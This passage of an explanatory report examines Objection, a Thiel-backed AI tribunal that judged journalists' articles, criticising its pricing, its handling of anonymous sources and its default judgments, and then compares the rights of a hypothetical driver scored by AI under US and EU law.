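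| $5,000 | From journalism, law enforcement or intelligence | 50 a day, until 24 hours after the verdict |
| $15,000 | Formerly of the FBI, CIA or NSA | 200 a day, until 30 days after the verdict |

The top package therefore allowed up to 6,000 replies after a verdict.

D'Souza's company argued that using models from several developers cancels out their blind spots, which would be true if the models made their mistakes independently. If five models were each right 80% of the time, the majority would be right 94% of the time if their mistakes were independent, but only 80% if they all made the same ones. Models from different developers showed similar gender biases when they judged quarrels, and Objection's models also read the same file, so a gap in it could mislead all of them.

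D'Souza also cited a University of Chicago paper in which GPT followed precedent 99% of the time and human judges did so 61% of the time. The paper concluded that GPT decided like a law student, not that it was a better judge. Following precedent is a different skill from working out what happened, and nobody seems to have published a test of how often Objection's tribunal got the facts right.

### Why anonymous sources scored low

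Objection ranked evidence by how close it was to the event. Original documents, court filings, emails and transaction records came first, and anonymous sources with no traceable origin came last. This is sensible because it should keep a tribunal from treating repetitions of a claim as independent confirmation.

The company did not always follow it. In one case, the British newspaper The Mirror had reported that Amazon workers were made to work around a dead colleague, a story it took, with credit, from the investigative outlet The Western Edge. The Intercept's *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism* reports that Objection's file contained other articles repeating the story, including one from People magazine, but not the original. Asked why the company was pursuing The Mirror's reporter, D'Souza replied that repetition is no defence to defamation. That is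 broadly right in law, but it does not explain why Objection would leave the people who investigated the story out of an inquiry into whether it was true.

D'Souza told Ward-Brennan, in *Meet the startup backed by Peter Thiel*, that his system rated an anonymous source "as low as a rumour" because nobody could replicate what the source had said. He has a point about readers, who can't tell a well-placed source from an invented one, or three sources from one person quoted three times. But an editor usually can. Straight Arrow News, for example, which published *This startup wants AI to police the media*, requires both the reporter and an editor to know who the source is.

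Suppose a newspaper has published 100 accusations based on confidential sources. Ninety are true, and the newspaper has documents to support 30 of those. A tribunal that ignores the sources can confirm those 30. The other 70 will look equally unsupported, although 60 of them (86%) are true. The burden of proof puts the author at a further disadvantage. Objection's *Author Notifications & Rights* warns that a verdict may go against authors who can't produce their sources if the objector's evidence is credible.

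Several weak sources can also amount to strong evidence together. If each independent source only doubled the odds that a story was true, ten of them would multiply the odds by about a thousand. In April the FBI director, Kash Patel, sued The Atlantic over an article that cited more than two dozen unnamed people. D'Souza thought the dispute was ideal for Objection, but a tribunal that rates each of those people's accounts as a rumour discards most of the evidence it would need to decide the case.

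D'Souza's solution was for journalists to upload information identifying their sources, so that the AI could check it and issue a certificate. An independent check that kept the names secret could be useful, much as Callisto's lawyers check sealed entries. But a source would have to trust a company whose main investor had financed the destruction of a news outlet, and which had promised at its launch to publish the entire record of each case.

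Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Straight Arrow News that the public would not get reporting like The Atlantic's without protection for anonymous sources. D'Souza did not deny that Objection might deter such sources. Asked about an Iranian dissident who would risk death by speaking openly, he said he admired people with the courage to do so.

### One complaint, from the journalist's side

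Gary Baum of The Hollywood Reporter was the first person Objection tried. beSpacific's *Peter Thiel-Backed Tribunal Is Putting Journalists on Trial* reproduces the opening of his account. On 21 April, six days after the launch, a young employee of the company emailed him about an objection to a sceptical article he had written five years earlier about Michael Sackler and his business. Sackler, a film financier and heir to the drug company Purdue Pharma, had filed the objection.

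The email linked to a page titled "Sackler v Baum (2026)", where a clock was counting down, apparently to the verdict. Baum could upload evidence and argue for his reading of the allegation, and the result would affect his Honor Index score. After consulting his editors, he replied that the magazine believed the article stood on its own. He added that he would like to write about Objection, and two weeks later he was interviewing its leaders.

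There was a verdict by then or soon afterwards. *The website putting journalists on trial* (Roush, 2026) quotes D'Souza telling Baum that it was part of a soft launch and that "building software is hard", but does not give the result. Under the company's rules, Baum's refusal would have led to a default judgment against him if Sackler's case cleared a minimum threshold of "credibility and strength". The rules do not define that threshold.

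Baum could consult editors and reply in a magazine. A private person who had posted the same claims would have had 24 hours to find five-year-old notes, and probably no audience for a reply.

### Few verdicts, then a closed site

Two weeks after the launch, Objection had published three rulings, according to Popular Information's *An oligarch’s dystopian scheme to discredit journalism with AI*. One supported the accusers by finding that sexual abuse had taken place at a Christian summer camp in Missouri. Another rejected CNN's claim that the podcaster Joe Rogan had promoted a livestock dewormer as a Covid treatment. The third found, with 89% confidence, that Brigitte Macron, the wife of the French president, is not a man, which leaves an 11% chance that a baseless conspiracy theory is true.

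Objection's employees had started every case the company had made public by then, so Sackler's was either not yet listed or missing from the count. Including the verdict on Baum's article, Objection had issued at least four decisions. The company told Baum it had dozens of cases. The known ones included a case about a *Wall Street Journal* report on a birthday note from Donald Trump to Jeffrey Epstein.

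The company took the site down in late May, about six weeks after the launch and shortly after The Intercept interviewed D'Souza. When The Intercept published the interview in June, the site carried only a notice that Objection was "rebuilding for an epistemic and primary sourced future". D'Souza said customers had asked for more complex investigations and were willing to pay much more for them. Objection had shown no sign of relaunching by early December 2026.

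### Who could afford it

D'Souza defends Objection by citing Hulk Hogan, the wrestler in whose name he sued Gawker for publishing a sex tape. He argues that if someone as famous as Hogan could not pay for a lawsuit that took years and cost millions of dollars, an ordinary person has no chance. He is right that courts are out of reach for most falsely accused people. A reasoned public finding for $2,000 could be worth a lot to someone who wants their name cleared more than damages, and Smith reports in *New Peter Thiel-backed venture lets anyone fight the press like a billionaire* that D'Souza sees vindication as the main motive.

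Hogan's case is an odd example, however, because the tape was real. Coda Story's *Peter Thiel is building a parallel justice system* points out that the jury awarded him $140 million for invasion of privacy and emotional harm. Objection ruled only on whether a statement was true, so it would have had to find for Gawker.

The $2,500 price was low for litigation but high for a household, and it bought the least experienced investigators. Asking an editor for a correction costs nothing, though editors can refuse. D'Souza told Baum his ideal customer was someone like Sackler, with "low distribution but high wealth", meaning a rich person without a large following. He said billionaires and chief executives had called him in tears over a single article. If he closed the site to serve customers who would pay more, the company was moving further from the people its argument was about. Nobody has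 published a list of paying clients, so some may have been ordinary people.

The same fee also let a rich person cheaply put pressure on a poor one. Since the objector needed no evidence and the author had to prove the statement, a wealthy man could make a former employee defend her account of his conduct for a fee he would hardly notice. The company's safeguards against abuse, which included the fee itself, a ban on anonymous objectors and limits on coordinated filing, would not stop a wealthy person acting alone under his own name.

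### Judged without agreeing to it

If both sides agreed to arbitration, Objection's ruling was binding. If the author did not agree, the company still investigated and published a ruling, but it was not binding. The company advised clients to make journalists sign an arbitration contract before an interview, which would have secured consent before anyone knew what the dispute was. Salon's *Thiel-backed AI project to block bad press looks like a bust* predicted that no serious journalist would sign.

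Objection's *Author FAQ* tells authors they are not "penalized by default". But Objection's *Declining & Default Judgment* says that an author who loses by default gets a lower Honor Index, and that the public record of anyone who declines will permanently show that they were "notified but chose not to participate". By contrast, the Copyright Claims Board, a US government tribunal for small copyright disputes, gives the person sued a period to opt out before the proceeding becomes active, according to its *Respondent Information*.

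Newspapers also publish damaging conclusions about people without their consent, as D'Souza could point out, and a newspaper that gets it wrong can do more harm than Objection did. But the subject of an article has not paid the reporter to write it, and a newspaper does not present its conclusion as the verdict in a case with two parties.

The Honor Index was a score from 0 to 1,000 that was meant to last beyond any single case, and D'Souza wanted every journalist in the world to have one. Objection's *Honor Index* bases the score on accuracy, sourcing, good faith and consistency. Ward-Brennan, however, reports that anonymous sources, emotive language, clickbait and politicised wording would lower it. The last three concern style, so a false story in neutral prose might lower its author's score less than a true one with a lurid headline.

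The score may also have influenced the verdicts. Objection's *How AI-Powered Judgments Work* states that the models consider only the evidence before them, but the glossary lists "historical credibility signals" among the factors they weigh. If the glossary is right, an author who ignored one notice would start the next case at a disadvantage, much as an unfounded note swayed the judges in Brown and colleagues' experiment.

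Objection had not publicly graded any real journalist by the end of April, so the effect of its scores can only be predicted. Salon called the project a dud because its rulings could not force anyone to do anything, but thought that a permanent score would still make reporters hesitate before writing about the powerful. Coda Story took the threat more seriously and advised journalists to refuse to take part. The site's early closure supports Salon's view that the project was a dud, though a similar score might have more effect on a freelancer whose next editor looked it up.

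### The procedure against the parts of due process

| Part | What the author got | What weakened it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The statement, the alleged meaning and a deadline | 24 hours to respond; a comment under the article could count as notice |
| Evidence | A public file | The investigator could stay anonymous until the case ended |
| Answer | A written reply and the right to submit evidence | The burden of proof, and little credit for confidential sources |
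| Impartial judge | Models from five developers | The objector's fee paid for the investigation |
| Reasons | A summary, an analysis of each claim and the models' full deliberations | Nothing obvious in the rules |
| Appeal | Review for new evidence, a specific error of reasoning or an unfair procedure | No second hearing |

Objection did best at giving reasons for its decisions. Varinder Kumar, the driver whom Uber removed over "a safety issue", would have learned far more from a file like this than he did from Uber. A transcript of the models' deliberation lets the author point to a mistake, though it does not prove that the models decided for the reasons they gave.

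Objection did worst on impartiality, mainly because of how it paid investigators. Its *Investigator Compensation & Access* promises them 70% of the fee, or $10,500 on a $15,000 case, when their evidence "materially supported the case determination". An investigator who found a document helping the losing side could expect less, so investigators had a financial incentive to guess the verdict and look for evidence that supported it. A flat fee would have removed this incentive.

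D'Souza said the company kept the investigator in the Amazon case anonymous because a rich and powerful person might try to bribe them. Yet he did not accept anonymous sources' fear of powerful people as a reason to give their evidence more weight.

An author who appealed had to show more than disagreement with the conclusion. Objection's *Judgments & Appeals* required a verdict under appeal to carry the label "in course of appeal". The price list did not provide for pausing the automatic replies during an appeal, so up to 200 a day could keep spreading the contested verdict. The replies were supposed to include up-to-date details, so they may have mentioned the appeal.

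## The legal rights of a person who is scored or accused

Objection wrote its own procedure, so the authors it put on trial had only the rights the company chose to give them. For other kinds of scoring, the law gives people rights that a company can't withhold, though these vary greatly from one law to another. The hypothetical case of a man named Ivo Marin illustrates the differences.

Marin, a hypothetical ride-hailing driver, is looking for a flat. A screening company uses AI to compile a report on him, with a risk score. The report wrongly includes a burglary conviction that belongs to someone with the same name. It also states that he "stole a passenger's phone", when the passenger had written only that her phone was missing after the ride. On 1 March 2027 a landlord turns him down because of the report. The ride-hailing company, which bought a copy, closes his account. This section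 considers his rights first if this happens in Ohio, and then if it happens in Italy.

### What Marin can demand in Ohio

Congress passed the Fair Credit Reporting Act in 1970 to regulate credit bureaus and background-check companies. It applies when a "consumer reporting agency" supplies a "consumer report". An agency is a business that regularly gathers or evaluates information about people to supply reports to others. A report is information about a person's credit, character, general reputation, personal characteristics or way of life that helps somebody decide on credit, insurance, a job or certain other transactions, such as a tenancy. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* calls this definition broad, and Marin's screening company clearly fits it.

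The Act does not guarantee a correct report. It requires "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy", so an agency can make a mistake without breaking the law. Marin's other rights let him find the mistake and have it removed:

| What Marin can demand | From whom | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a report contributed to the refusal, with the agency's name and contact details | Landlord | No fixed number of days |
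| A free copy of his file | Screening company | He must ask within 60 days of the notice |
| An investigation of the entries he disputes, and removal or correction of any that are wrong or that the company can't verify | Screening company | 30 days, or 45 if he sends more information in the meantime |
| The result in writing | Screening company | Five business days after the investigation ends |

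If Marin disputes the conviction on 10 March, the company has until 9 April to investigate. By then the landlord will probably have let the flat to someone else, which is roughly what happened to Chris Robinson. Job applicants are protected earlier, because an employer must show them the report before rejecting them. That might not help Marin with the ride-hailing company, since some courts have held that this rule does not cover independent contractors.

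The Act also restricts what an agency may report from interviews with someone's neighbours, friends or associates. The agency may not report a damaging claim from an interview unless it has taken reasonable steps to confirm the claim with another source who has independent and direct knowledge, or the person interviewed was the best possible source. The agency need not reveal these people's names in the file, though a court can order it to. This rule is similar to the test for independent reports, but it applies to personal interviews, so it probably doesn't cover software that collects written complaints and posts.

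An employer that hires an outside firm to investigate suspected misconduct at work is mostly exempt from the US Fair Credit Reporting Act. If it then punishes the accused, it must give them a summary of the findings but doesn't have to name the sources.

### When an error counts as harm

Thomas Robins sued Spokeo, a website that compiles profiles of people, because its profile described him as a wealthy, married father in his fifties with a graduate degree. He said none of it was true. The mistakes were flattering, but they could make an employer think he was overqualified. In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a breach of the Fair Credit Reporting Act does not by itself entitle anyone to sue in federal court. The person must also have suffered "concrete" harm, and the Court doubted that a wrong postcode would qualify. The following year, a lower court decided that errors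 like those about Robins could hurt a job seeker and allowed his case to continue.

The later ruling in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) matters more to people who have been wrongly accused. The credit bureau TransUnion had compared customers' first and last names with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers, and marked anyone whose name matched as a possible suspect. The Supreme Court let 1,853 people claim damages for inaccurate reports because TransUnion had sent the reports to businesses. The other 6,332 people in the lawsuit could not claim damages because nobody outside the company had seen the same false mark in their files. Marin meets this requirement because two companies read his report. Someone who discovered the error before any landlord asked about them could still have it corrected, but probably could not get damages from a federal court.

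### Whether a hiring score is a report

Many companies that score people say they are not reporting agencies. A lawsuit against Eightfold AI, whose software ranks job applicants for employers such as Microsoft and Chevron, may settle when that argument holds. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over ‘Hidden’ Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports that two applicants sued on 20 January 2026, alleging that the company sold hidden reports on them and gave them no chance to correct errors. According to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026), they also allege that Eightfold collected social media profiles, location data and online activity, and labelled people with terms such as "introvert" before anyone had read their applications.

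Eightfold told the press that it does not "scrape social media and the like". MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports that in April the company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that employers build its software into their own systems and use it internally to analyse what applicants provide.

Polenberg (2026), a business trial lawyer, sides with Eightfold in *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit*. He wants courts to ask who gathered and analysed the information, who delivered a report to somebody else, and who controlled the system. He argues that software responding to a prompt does not itself decide to assess anyone, and that legislatures should write new laws if old ones don't fit AI. His questions are sensible, but his argument about prompts would also exempt credit bureaus, which the Act was written for, because they produce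 a report only when a bank requests one. The origin of the data seems a better test. Eightfold resembles a maker of spreadsheet software if it analysed only the CVs that applicants sent to an employer, but it looks much more like the kind of agency the Act covers if it added facts from elsewhere.

The case moved from state to federal court in California. On 1 October, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described the question as open.

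The same test would cover some systems for handling accusations and not others. A company that scores its drivers using its passengers' complaints is probably outside the Act, which exempts a business's information about its own dealings with a person. A company that pooled complaints from several platforms and sold the result would find it much harder to deny that it was a reporting agency.

### What Marin can demand in Italy

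In Italy, Marin's main protection is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018 to nearly every organisation that handles information about identifiable people. It applies whether or not anyone used the information for a job or a loan. Binns and Edwards count more than 120 jurisdictions outside Europe with data protection laws.

Marin can write to the screening company, the landlord and the ride-hailing company, because each of them holds data about him.

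| Right | What it could do for Marin |
|---|---|
| Access | Give him a copy of his data and any available information about where it came from |
| Correction | Remove the namesake's conviction and make the summary match what the passenger wrote |
| Restriction | Stop most uses of the disputed data while the company checks it |
| Erasure | Delete data that the company had no lawful reason to hold |

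Each company must reply within a month, or within three if the request is complicated. If Marin writes on 10 March, he should have an answer by 10 April, or by 10 June at the latest. A company that corrects or deletes something must also tell everyone it sent the data to, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If a company refuses his request, he can complain to the data protection authority or go to court.

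Data about crimes has extra protection. A private company may process records of convictions and offences only under official control or where a law allows it, so the screening company may have had no right to use the burglary record, whoever it belonged to. In a 2019 case about Google, the EU Court of Justice held that this protection covers reports of an investigation or trial even if the person turned out to be innocent. It is less clear whether the protection also covers a complaint that never reached the police, like the passenger's.

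### Who made the decision?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone and that affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. One exception is a decision that is necessary for a contract, but a company that relies on this exception must still let the person state their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

Marin's landlord read the report and then turned him down, so a human appears to have made the decision. The Court of Justice closed part of this gap in the SCHUFA case. A German woman was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit bureau, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it worked but kept the weights secret, and argued that its clients made the decisions. The Court held in December 2023 that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the client "draws strongly"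 on it. Otherwise she would have had nobody to question, because the lender did not know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA said it had made no decision.

Marin could therefore demand a human review from the screening company if he can show that the landlord relied heavily on the score. The lie detector experiment suggests that a landlord who asks for a score will usually follow it, but Marin has no easy way to find out whether his landlord did.

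The Court's February 2025 ruling on Dun & Bradstreet Austria determines what explanation Marin can expect. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit check. The Court ruled that the firm must explain, in a way the customer can understand, which of her data it used and how. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result might be. If the firm claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the firm's interest against the customer's. If Marin were told that his score would have been good without the burglary conviction, he would see the mistake at once.

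Regulators also enforce Article 22. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically closing drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. Suspected fraud led to temporary closure, and persistently low customer ratings could lead to permanent closure, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The French regulator CNIL's notice *Automated decisions* (2026) states that no human took part in these decisions. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine. French drivers complained in 2020 and waited six years for a decision that is still not final. The fine does not compensate them for lost income.

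### Reasons for a removed driver

The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 gives much faster rights to people who find work through an app. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. If an automated system made or supported the decision, the worker must receive written reasons no later than the day it takes effect, and a contact person to discuss the facts with. The word "supported" makes this rule broader than Article 22 of the GDPR, because it covers decisions in which an employee approves the software's recommendation.

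Marin should therefore have his reasons on 1 March. If he asks for a review on 4 March, the company must send a substantiated reply by 18 March. If the closure infringed his rights, the company must correct it within two weeks of the decision, by 15 March, or pay compensation if it can't reverse the closure. The deadline for correcting the mistake may therefore pass before the deadline for answering his letter.

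The directive also helps drivers who are never removed but keep losing the best trips. Platforms must tell workers the main parameters their systems use, how much each counts and how a worker's data or behaviour affects the outcome. A driver can also request an explanation of a particular decision. These rules would not stop a system like Uber's S-RAD from treating late-night work as a risk, but drivers could find out that it does.

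Requiring a human decision protects the accused only if a person actually makes the decision. The directive requires platforms to employ enough trained people to oversee their systems, with the authority to override them, and protects those people from dismissal for doing so. It does not specify how long they must spend on a case or whether they must speak to the accused first. The directive's rights to reasons and review do not cover "business users" as defined in a 2019 regulation, broadly self-employed people who sell to consumers through a platform. That regulation has its own rules on reasons and complaints.

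EU member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of it, while Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status. About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*, reports union warnings that some countries intend to weaken their existing labour laws while implementing the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted eight states that had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark, and noted that the Court of Justice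 can fine governments for such delays.

The delay matters to drivers because a directive binds governments, and a worker generally can't enforce it against a private company until there is a national law. If Marin drove in Berlin and Germany still had no such law in March, he would have to rely on the GDPR and wait a month for an answer instead of getting one the same day. Wrongful removals do not seem rare. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared, though workers with a grievance may have been more likely to answer.

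### The ban on social scoring

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) has banned some AI systems that score people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban applies to both companies and governments. It covers systems whose scores lead to bad treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to bad treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour.

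The landlord's refusal may fall under this ban, because a passenger's complaint about a driver has little to do with renting a flat. The ride-hailing company used the complaint to decide whether he could keep driving, which is closely related, so closing the account would break the ban only if it was unjustified or disproportionate. The European Commission's guidelines, published the same month, treat ordinary customer ratings of a driver or host as outside the ban, unless an AI system combines them with other information to evaluate the person. The guidelines do not bind the courts. Marin could report the screening company to the authority that enforces the Act, but the ban gives him no right to an answer by a particular date.

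The Act's other rules on scoring people concern "high-risk" systems, which include those that help to decide on hiring, dismissal, credit or public benefits. Their makers must test them for accuracy, keep records and allow for human oversight, but an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act also gives a person harmed by a high-risk system the right to an explanation of its role in the decision, but this right depends on the same classification and probably can't be used before December 2027. The closure of Marin's account would fall under work on the list of high-risk uses, but the refusal of the flat would not qualify because the list does not mention private landlords.

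The Act also classifies AI for alternative dispute resolution as high-risk, but its preamble limits this to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. Objection's rulings on authors who had refused arbitration had no such effects.

### Where these laws stop

American law would treat the same report quite differently if a woman bought it before meeting Marin for dinner. A service that vets only dates is probably not a reporting agency, because its reports aren't used to decide on loans, jobs or tenancies. If the woman cancelled, she would not have to tell Marin why, and the service would not have to investigate the burglary conviction.

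European law covers more of private life but exempts people who handle data for purely personal or household purposes. A woman can warn three friends about Marin without taking on any duties under the GDPR. The exemption does not cover a warning posted on a website that anyone can read, as the Court of Justice held in 2003 in the case of a Swedish church volunteer who had written about her colleagues online. The exemption also does not protect companies that run apps like Tea.

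Many important decisions also fall outside employment and credit. The Sipekne'katik First Nation cancelled a concert because of a search result. Clubs, volunteer groups and dating apps exclude people on similar grounds. If a dating app bans an American based on complaints made to the app itself, the Fair Credit Reporting Act gives that person no right to learn what another user reported.

Systems that only inform a human leave a further gap. A manager might ask a chatbot about Marin, read that he stole a phone and quietly give the job to someone else. The chatbot's maker would deny being a reporting agency, with a better argument than Eightfold's, because it does not set out to supply reports on job applicants. If the maker is right, the manager owes Marin no notice. Under the GDPR, Marin could demand a correction, but only if he knew the answer existed. The regulation also requires anyone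 who obtains data about a person from another source to tell that person unasked, normally within a month, what the data is for and where it came from. Unlike the American notice, this does not depend on a refusal, so the manager would probably owe it to Marin, but Marin could hardly find out if the manager ignored the duty. It is also uncertain whether SCHUFA covers a few sentences from a chatbot, as opposed to a score.

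### Correction, free speech and the accuser's safety

A right to quick correction is easiest to justify in cases of mistaken identity. Nobody loses anything when the screening company deletes the namesake's conviction from Marin's file, because the true record stays with the other man and no accuser said anything about Marin.

The missing phone is a harder case, because the passenger may be telling the truth. "Marin stole a phone" is an inaccurate summary of the passenger's complaint, but "a passenger reported a phone missing after a ride" would be accurate even if the phone had slipped under the seat. Correcting the summary does not silence the passenger, but deleting the complaint does, and the American rule can lead to that. The screening company has to delete the entry if it can't verify it within 30 days, perhaps because the passenger is afraid to answer. A thief would benefit from this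 as much as Marin does. Tea's practice of removing posts whose authors did not reply in time had the same flaw.

The GDPR's right to erasure does not apply where the data is necessary for free expression, and EU states must make exceptions for journalism. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that Google must remove a link if the person it concerns provides evidence that the page is manifestly inaccurate. The person does not have to win a lawsuit against the website first, but Google does not have to investigate on their behalf. This protects true warnings but harms innocent people who have no evidence. For example, a man can prove that a conviction is someone else's far more easily than he can disprove an accusation about what happened when he was alone with someone in his car.

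Both laws offer a compromise that keeps the complaint but attaches the accused's own statement. American agencies that help people write the statement may limit it to 100 words. Readers of the report would then see both sides, but a statement does not change a score. If the landlord sees only the score, Marin's statement is useless unless the company also recalculates that score.

In Russmedia, decided on 2 December 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an advertisement that an unknown person had placed on a Romanian website. The advertisement falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. The site removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The Court held that the operator shared responsibility for the personal data in the advertisement and could not rely on the EU's usual protection for companies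 that host other people's content. Before publishing an advertisement with sensitive data, such as information about someone's sex life, an operator must check whether the advertiser is the person shown. If not, it must refuse the advertisement unless the person shown has explicitly consented or another legal exception applies.

This would have spared the woman in Romania a great deal of harm. Applied to accusations, it could silence accusers, since a man would not consent to a post saying that he had assaulted someone. The ruling concerned advertisements on a marketplace, and a court might well find that a warning about violence falls under one of the exceptions. But an operator facing fines has a reason to refuse doubtful posts. It would also have to identify the people who write them, and those records can leak, as Tea's did.

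The right of access can expose an accuser, because it includes any available information about where the data came from. The GDPR provides that giving someone a copy of their data must not harm the rights of others, so a company can often withhold the accuser's name. But if a passenger reports that her phone went missing after a ride, withholding her name does little to protect her, because proper reasons for the decision would have to mention the phone and the ride. The driver could then identify her. Leaving out the ride would protect her better, but the driver could not answer the accusation. Varinder Kumar was in that position after Uber removed him. None of the four laws protects a passenger from a driver who retaliates.
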